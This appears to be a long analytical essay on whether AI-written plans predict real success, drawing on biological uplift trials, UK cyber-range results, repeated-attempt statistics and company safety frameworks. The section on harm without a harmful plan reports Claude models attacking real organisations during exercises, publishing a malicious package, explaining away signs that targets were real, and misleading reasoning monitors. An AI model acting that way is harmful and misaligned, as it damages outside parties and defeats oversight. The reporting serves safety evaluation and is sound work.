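Ordinary steps are probably easier than these questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. They also used single questions without tools, so an agent that can check its work might do better. However, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. This could be a problem for agents that work from screenshots, because a model may know which button it needs and still misread the page.

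### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would give every generation of model the same new tasks, with the same tools, time limit and computing budget. The same judges would score both the plans and the results, and each model would attempt each task several times. The researchers would also swap plans between generations, so that old models carry out new models' plans and new models carry out old models' plans. Without that swap, they couldn't tell whether a higher success rate came from better plans or better execution.

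For example, suppose such a swap replaces the invented agent from the first section with one that writes sound plans for 90% of tasks instead of 80% and finishes 70% of those tasks instead of half, but is otherwise the same.

| | Old model carries out the plan | New model carries out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's plans | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| New model's plans | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The success rate rises by 22 points between generations, from 0.42 to 0.64. Better plans alone add 4 points, better execution alone adds 16, and combining the two adds the remaining 2. Someone who tested each model only on its own plans would see the total rise but couldn't tell which skill had improved.

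No one seems to have run this full design, but several studies cover parts of it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* gave models from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro the same problems and instructions, and no tools, but did not execute their plans. METR keeps most of its tasks fixed while the software changes, but doesn't score plans. The revision experiment in *Agent Planning Benchmark* changed the plan while holding the task and executor fixed, but only for three models of similar age. Si, Yang and colleagues had two models code the same ideas and found that the executor had a large effect, but both models came from 2025.

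TasteVal comes closest to comparing models' planning alone, since it uses one coding agent to run every designer's experiments, but its scores combine planning with replanning. Jaffe and Sherburn could score each first plan separately with little extra work, because the designs are already written down. Extending the comparison back to GPT-4 would be harder, because companies eventually withdraw old models, which then can't be tested.

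## Biological risk: written plans compared with laboratory work

Letting people try to make a biological weapon would be unsafe, so AI companies have mostly tested whether AI helps by asking volunteers to write a plan, some with AI and some with only the internet, and having experts mark the results. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than without it. A few researchers have also tested whether novices could do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. In 2025, AI more than doubled the marks for written plans but did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the laboratory work.

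### From quizzes to written plans

Quizzes are the easiest tests to run. According to Epoch AI, models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 and now clearly score above them. METR (2026) notes that on harder questions about virology troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts working in their own specialties. But a high quiz score doesn't show that a user could do anything with the answers. Anthropic also argues that a fair test has to compare a model with the simplest alternative, the internet, where much of the same information may be available.

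In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation studied the planning of hypothetical biological attacks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Is EA Biosecurity Work Limited to Restricting LLM Biological Use?*, they found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI published a text-based study the same year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

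### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic described that trial in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps such a project would need.

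The internet group averaged 25% of the marks, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4. Every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant extra risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stricter protections. The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the internet group's 25%.

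In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants had PhD-level training in biology but no expertise in biological weapons or defense. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and scientists had already published the method. The marking scheme had 96 points and included 18 critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail.

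| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet, but their best protocol still had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The group with Opus 4.5, an older model, appears to have done better than the group with Mythos Preview. This may be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, but with groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

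None of these protocols would have worked if followed to the letter, whether it had seven critical failures or four. The difference matters only to someone who can find and correct the mistakes. If that person has a 50% chance of catching each mistake, independently, the chance of catching them all is 0.8% with seven mistakes and 6% with four. If the chance of catching each one is 90%, those figures rise to 48% and 66%. The danger of a flawed protocol therefore depends heavily on the reader's skill. Anthropic adds that the gap between protocol and execution would remain large even with a perfect protocol, since the laboratory work is difficult for experts too.

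Another ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for catastrophic scenarios. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also saw the model develop a participant's unworkable idea at length without objecting to it. Models in *Agent Planning Benchmark* similarly wrote plans for tasks that no plan could complete.

More than a dozen specialists worked through scenarios with the model and got further, with most reaching a plan they thought had only narrow gaps. The median expert rated the model a useful time-saver, two biology experts compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it the top rating. Several found that it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One of them warned that this might be partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field, which would also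 make plans look better to non-specialists.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those using AI could switch between several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

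Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and about 17% with AI, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those two figures is only 3.4, so the 4.16 estimate probably adjusts for differences between tasks.

Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which helps explain the result. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with it. In the Mythos Preview trial, the model also made slightly fewer critical failures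 when working alone than when biologists used it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups got four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

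The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with safer materials. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work themselves, with as many attempts as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

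The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. Because so few people completed the tasks, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the completion rate.

The AI group had slightly higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. A difference at least that large in the AI group's favor would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a larger and statistically significant difference. That comparison is less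 reliable because these people aren't a random sample of those who started.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but AI may not help, and it is unlikely to multiply the success rate by more than about 2.6.

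AI also seems to have helped people get further through tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people reach later steps ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group came to think that AI had helped them less, while those in the internet group, who couldn't use it, became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show what written instructions leave out. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

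### Partial marks and finished work

| What people had to do | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a weapons-acquisition plan (Anthropic, Claude Opus 4) | 63% of marks | 25% of marks | 2.5 |
| Solve biology problems at a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | About 17% correct | About 5% correct | 4.2 (estimate) |
| Succeed at a typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate) | – | – | 1.4 |
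| Complete the core laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% of people | 6.6% of people | 0.8 |

These trials used models from about the same period, and the ratios fall sharply from written plans to laboratory work. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, as with TravelPlanner's lenient and strict counts, because the first ratio compares marks while the last compares finished work. Both of Anthropic's groups would have scored zero if it had counted only plans without a critical failure, and marks for each completed step would have put Hong and colleagues' AI group above the group without AI.

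The participants also differed in their experience with language models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had worked on testing the models, whereas Hong and colleagues suspect that their novices needed more practice at getting good answers from them. Nobody has tested the same people on both planning and laboratory work, which would show directly whether people who write better plans also do better in the laboratory.

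### Bad advice or lack of practice

The result seemed to support the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily learn from text. If so, better AI advice wouldn't help novices much. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the trial.

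One DNA task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the bench. However, many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

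Of the 60 people who had requested any materials, 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and another four used the right ones with the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did.

These counts can be put into the formula that splits success by soundness. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 (48%) had a sound plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. People with the wrong materials or method could not succeed, so the overall success rate was 0.48 × 0.41, or 20%. Planning and execution were about equally serious obstacles. If all 60 had chosen the right materials and method and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

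That projection may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can know whether those who chose incorrectly would have failed anyway. Their count also covers only the AI group, so it can't show how much uplift better advice would have produced. But it does show that many failures blamed on execution began with a bad planning decision, often based on the models' advice.

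### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless three-day procedure. Five used only the internet, and the other five used both the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the larger trial.

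| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the intended product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favorable to the AI group would occur about 26% of the time. Experts also gave advice to anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of the method and say it was too small for statistically significant results.

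The study's observations are more informative than its counts. In early sessions, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Many machines do have a red button, so the advice might look fine to someone reading the protocol, but it confused novices using the actual machine. Web agents make a similar mistake when they try to open links that don't exist. The red button errors seemed to stop with o1, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

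Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should record in detail how AI changes people's behavior, because studies of this kind will rarely be large enough to give a clear statistical answer. The trial with 153 people partly supports this argument, because its main comparison was inconclusive even at that size, and much of what was learned came from records of steps, notebooks and conversations.

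### What forecasters had expected

Before the results of the larger trial came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core work. The researchers had assumed higher rates when they planned the trial, 18.8% and 40.4%.

Both sets of estimates were far too high. With four completions among 77 people, the true rate for novices with AI is unlikely to be above about 13%, less than half what the forecasters expected. They also overestimated the rate for the internet group. They expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, which is harder to reject because it lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the work was harder for novices than the forecasters thought, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong about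 how much AI helps.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently think laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But agreement after sharing forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy, because people also move toward the group's view when the group is wrong.

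### How much the laboratory trial rules out

Critics of the reassuring reading are right that the trial was too small to exclude a real gain. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success in the core work, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and makes very large gains unlikely, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished.

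The trial was easier than reality in some ways. The participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, some of the tasks were simplified, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways. The participants could work and study only during the sessions, and the trial ended after eight weeks, while a determined person outside it could take longer and might get help from others.

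The age of the models is the most serious limit on what the trial can show about current risk. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, in the last weeks of the trial, and AI has improved greatly since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the older models did. Both changes would especially help novices, who are the least able to notice wrong advice or ask a precise question.

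How much 2026 models would help novices is unknown. If better advice fixed every wrong choice in the DNA task and nothing else changed, the success rate might double. The core work also requires success at other tasks, where the obstacles may be different. No public trial of similar size seems to have tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory, so the newest evidence is about the quality of the advice, not what people managed to do with it.

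### Novices or experts

Another objection is that these trials tested novices, although experts with AI would become dangerous sooner. Trained biologists don't have to learn everything at once, because they already have the hands-on skills that AI text conveys badly. They can also recognize wrong advice, as experts did in the Mythos Preview trials, and so turn a flawed plan into a workable one. On this view, novice trials will reveal the danger too late.

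The main argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. If few people have the skills to do great harm, that scarcity protects everyone, and AI could remove the protection by giving more people those skills. Zhang and colleagues see this in their results, and conclude that more people can now obtain the knowledge to attempt misuse. Their evidence covers only knowledge, and the laboratory trial shows how much can still go wrong after someone has that knowledge.

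There is even less evidence from real laboratories about experts. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Working scientists don't lack basic skills, so inexperience can't be the only reason AI helps less with laboratory work than with work on paper. But a survey of ordinary research is weak evidence about a small team with a specific harmful goal. Faster reading and design might be enough to make a difference to such a team.

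Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons reflect this division. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as well-funded teams with expert support, cause catastrophes far worse than past ones like COVID-19.

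In April 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below CB-2 because the model had weak scientific judgment and trouble telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities and again placed the model below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

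In September, MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision on the next version, Mythos 5.1. Because Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help people who have basic training, its tests now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. MCNAIR urged the company to run larger tests with people, develop new tests for this higher threshold with outside groups, and commission independent assessments. The reviewers knew of no automated test for that threshold newer than one from May.

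In November 2026, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. The April decision relied on written plans, expert opinions and design work at a computer, and Anthropic was still supporting longer studies of how much laboratory skill matters.

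## When plan quality overstates danger and when it understates it

In computer security, the agent that writes a plan can also carry it out, because attacking a network requires no laboratory or physical work. Researchers can therefore let an agent attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. In the biological trials, by contrast, people had to do the physical work, and AI helped them much less with that than with writing.

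If a reader treats the share of workable plans as the chance that an attempt to cause harm would succeed, plan quality overstates danger when the actor's real chance is lower and understates it when the real chance is higher. The invented agent from the first section finished 42% of its tasks but wrote sound plans for 80%, so its plan quality would overstate the danger of a single attempt. If it made four independent attempts, each from a fresh plan, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.58^4, or about 89%, and the 80% figure would understate the danger.

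Someone who wants to rely on a plan score can check which way it is likely to err.

| Condition | How to check it | Likely error in the plan score |
|---|---|---|
| The work needs skills or equipment that the actor lacks | Have people with similar skills try a harmless version | Overstates danger |
| The work needs many steps without a fatal error | Count completed tasks, not single steps | Overstates danger |
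| Judges reward plausible writing | Compare their earlier scores with results | Overstates danger |
| The agent learns from feedback | Run the task with and without feedback | Understates danger |
| A skilled person fills in the gaps | Measure how much help the model needs to finish | Understates danger |
| The model refuses to write the plan | Test it with its safeguards off | Understates danger |
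| The actor can try many times | Estimate the cost of an attempt, the risk of detection and how alike the failures are | Understates danger |

Several of these conditions can hold at once. Most concern the actor or the setting, so the same plan can be harmless when one person uses it and dangerous when another does.

### From single tasks to whole attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on narrow tasks that each involve one kind of skill, and on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to complete a whole chain of steps. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level narrow tasks but completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 attempts. Anyone who judged the model by the narrow tasks alone would have overestimated its chance of finishing a whole attack.

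In a later round, GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were independent and every error were fatal, its accuracy per step would be about 96%. The table combines that round, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with the December results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Full completions |
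|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and its designers built a route through it for the agent to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

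GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be below about 78%. For this model and this kind of network, unreliability over long tasks is no longer a good reason to discount a plan.

Real networks can be harder to hack than simulated ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulation, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. The outside evaluator Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top tier, Elite.

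Active defense can greatly limit what an attacking agent achieves. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 defended two simulated networks. On one, the attacking agent took over the network when it was undefended but compromised no machines when the defender was present. On the other, the defender raised the time to compromise from about 4 hours to 12 and cut the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6. Results with a different defending model suggest that a defender helps only if it acts well. The paper dates from April 2026, so it can't show whether the same defender would stop GPT-6.2 Astra.

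### Finding a weakness and using it

An attacker has to find a weakness in a system and then exploit it. A claimed weakness is a little like a plan, since it may look right and still lead nowhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit weaknesses. Anthropic had already given the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software.

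The evidence was clearest for exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

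It was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious weaknesses were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much spending. According to the startup AISLE, some small open models can also spot several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

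A test that asked models only to point out weaknesses might therefore have missed most of the jump. A small model and Mythos Preview might both recognize a flaw that only Mythos Preview could do much to exploit. Epoch AI also found that organizations generally got fewer false alarms from Mythos Preview, partly because the model could check a suspected weakness by trying to exploit it. Better execution can improve plans too, because an agent that tests its own ideas will discard many that would have looked plausible to a judge and then failed.

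### Feedback, expert help and refusals

A written plan shows what an agent knows before it has tried anything. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from trying again, giving models far larger token budgets than usual and up to 999 submissions per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, extra submissions raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points when the models got no useful feedback, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct.

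Some of that gain may come from ruling out wrong guesses, but an attacker can do that too, because an agent that tries to enter a network usually learns at once whether it got in. Feedback helped much less on some other tests, so its value has to be measured for each task.

An agent can also score low just because the tester's token limit stopped it early. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. AISI reports that GPT-5.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, solved five of the six longest tasks in a similar set every time. Without that limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

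In Zero Energy, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The designers had planted no route, so a plan written before the attack could hardly have described the route that worked. A judge would probably have given such a plan a low score for being vague. Nobody scored the models' first plans, so this is an inference, but it fits the household and customer-service experiments, where many low-scored plans succeeded.

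A skilled partner can also make up for what a model lacks. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind estimated how much expert help, in bits of information, a model needed to finish a task. When the model could not continue alone, an expert picked the best of several actions it proposed. Picking one of eight proposals gives the model at most 3 bits (log2(8) = 3). They found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models they tested, but did see early warning signs.

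Those models are long out of date, but the measure is still useful. Two models may both fail a task, yet one may need expert help at every step and the other only once or twice. The second is far more dangerous in an expert's hands, but both would get the same pass/fail score.

Refusals can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that, if they didn't refuse, the newer model could write a workable plan for 90% of these requests and the older one for 50%. At the reported refusal rates, a judge who counts refusals as failures would give the newer model about 8% and the older one about 21%, even though the newer one is more capable.

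The lower score fairly measures what an ordinary user can get, so evaluators should count refusals when assessing how safe a product is, but not when assessing what the model could do for someone who gets around them. Repeated requests may succeed where one fails, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.

Refusals also offer little protection once similar models are free to download, since users can remove the safeguards. In its 2025 tests of cyber ability, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones. The gap was smaller in a later comparison, though it covered the leading models only up to February 2026.

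### Fifty attempts at 5%

An actor who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (s = 0.05) and there are 50 independent attempts (n = 50), the chance that they all fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The chance of at least one success is about 92%. Judges could therefore be right to give a plan a 5% chance of working on any one attempt, and it could still be almost certain to work eventually for someone with enough time and money to keep trying.

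Attempts on the same target often fail for the same reason, though. The network may have no weakness that the model can use, in which case the fiftieth attempt is as hopeless as the first. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that the formula then gives an upper limit. If the success rate θ varies from target to target, the correct figure is

P(at least one success) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^n]

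where E is the average over targets. In every row of the table, a single attempt on a randomly chosen target has a 5% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts, 5% on every target | 92% |
| 50 attempts on one target; half of targets are impossible, 10% on the rest | 50% |
| 50 attempts on one target; nine in ten are impossible, 50% on the rest | 10% |
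| Up to 50 attempts, 5% each, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 34% |
| Money or time for only 10 independent attempts | 40% |

In the second row, a correlation of only about 0.05 between two attempts on the same target lowers the figure from 92% to 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same kind of slowdown in real results. On any single math problem or harmful request, the chance of success rose with extra attempts as the basic formula predicts, but the average over all of them rose much more slowly because some had a very low chance of success per attempt.

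An attacker who doesn't care which target they succeed against can avoid much of this limit. In the second row, one attempt on each of 50 different targets brings the chance of at least one success back up to 92%, provided that the impossible targets are scattered at random. Spreading attempts across targets won't help if the problem is in the agent, such as a tendency to give up early, because the agent will have the same problem on every target.

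The time and money an attempt takes vary greatly between fields. Fifty runs in Zero Energy would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per solution. They would take 32 days one after another, or less than a day if run in parallel at the median speed. If one attempt at a biological project took eight weeks, as the laboratory trial did, 50 attempts in a row would take more than seven years.

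Splitting a fixed budget into more attempts may help very little. McFadyen and colleagues found that one long run solved 67.3% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Pro, while ten runs a tenth as long solved 70.1%. On some tests, the newest models did better with the single long run.

Detection lowers the chance further by ending the campaign or prompting the owner to fix the weakness. If each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding is at most

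s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

With s = 0.05 and d = 0.1, that is about 34%, nearly all of it from the first 20 or so attempts. Zero Energy had no defenders who could react to a failure, so its results can't show how large d would be on a real network.

The actor also has to recognize the attempt that worked. Bay and Yearick note that a correct answer among many wrong ones is of little use to someone who can't identify it. An intruder can see when they have gained access to a system, but a person with 50 laboratory protocols would have to test each one.

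Testers face the reverse problem when they see no successes in a few runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not mean the chance of success is zero. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt would fail all of ten independent attempts about 60% of the time. A tester who then called the attack impossible would be wrong, because the same agent would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

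### Harm without a harmful plan

A model can also do serious harm while working on its assigned task. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July and named the partner as Irregular.

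- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used access from one of them to reach a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
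- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realized that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found recklessness and a tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real, but no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to hide evidence.

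A test of dangerous plans would have missed all of this. In such a test, evaluators ask a model for help with something harmful and score whether the resulting plan would work. Here the models had permission to break into a practice machine, and "find the target, get in and retrieve the hidden text" would have been a good plan. The same words describe the attack on the real company. The attack was harmful because of who owned the machine, and a judge could not have learned that from the plan.

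The models' written reasoning could also have misled a judge. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behavior, and they accepted this claim and missed the incident. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. In July, Anthropic had also largely accepted the models' statements about what they believed. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

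A higher score on a hacking test would not have provided the missing warning either. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. Anthropic tested for both before release, but had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

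Similar behavior has appeared elsewhere. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attacking agents widened their attack to the infrastructure running the test after a defender blocked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during AISI's testing. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a mistaken connection was not the cause.

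### What the companies count as evidence

A safety framework is a company's published rules for deciding how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for what a model could do or help people do, which allows several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework permits automated tests as well as slower studies, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous abilities and laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests, meant to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level.

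The evidence the companies accept in practice depends more on the subject than on the company. For biology, Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview included written plans and expert opinions, but for computer security all three companies report completed tasks. Epoch AI lists these tests and the widely varying ways they count success. The last column shows the average score for an agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt.

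| Company | Test of completed tasks | What counts as success | Score of the 5% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
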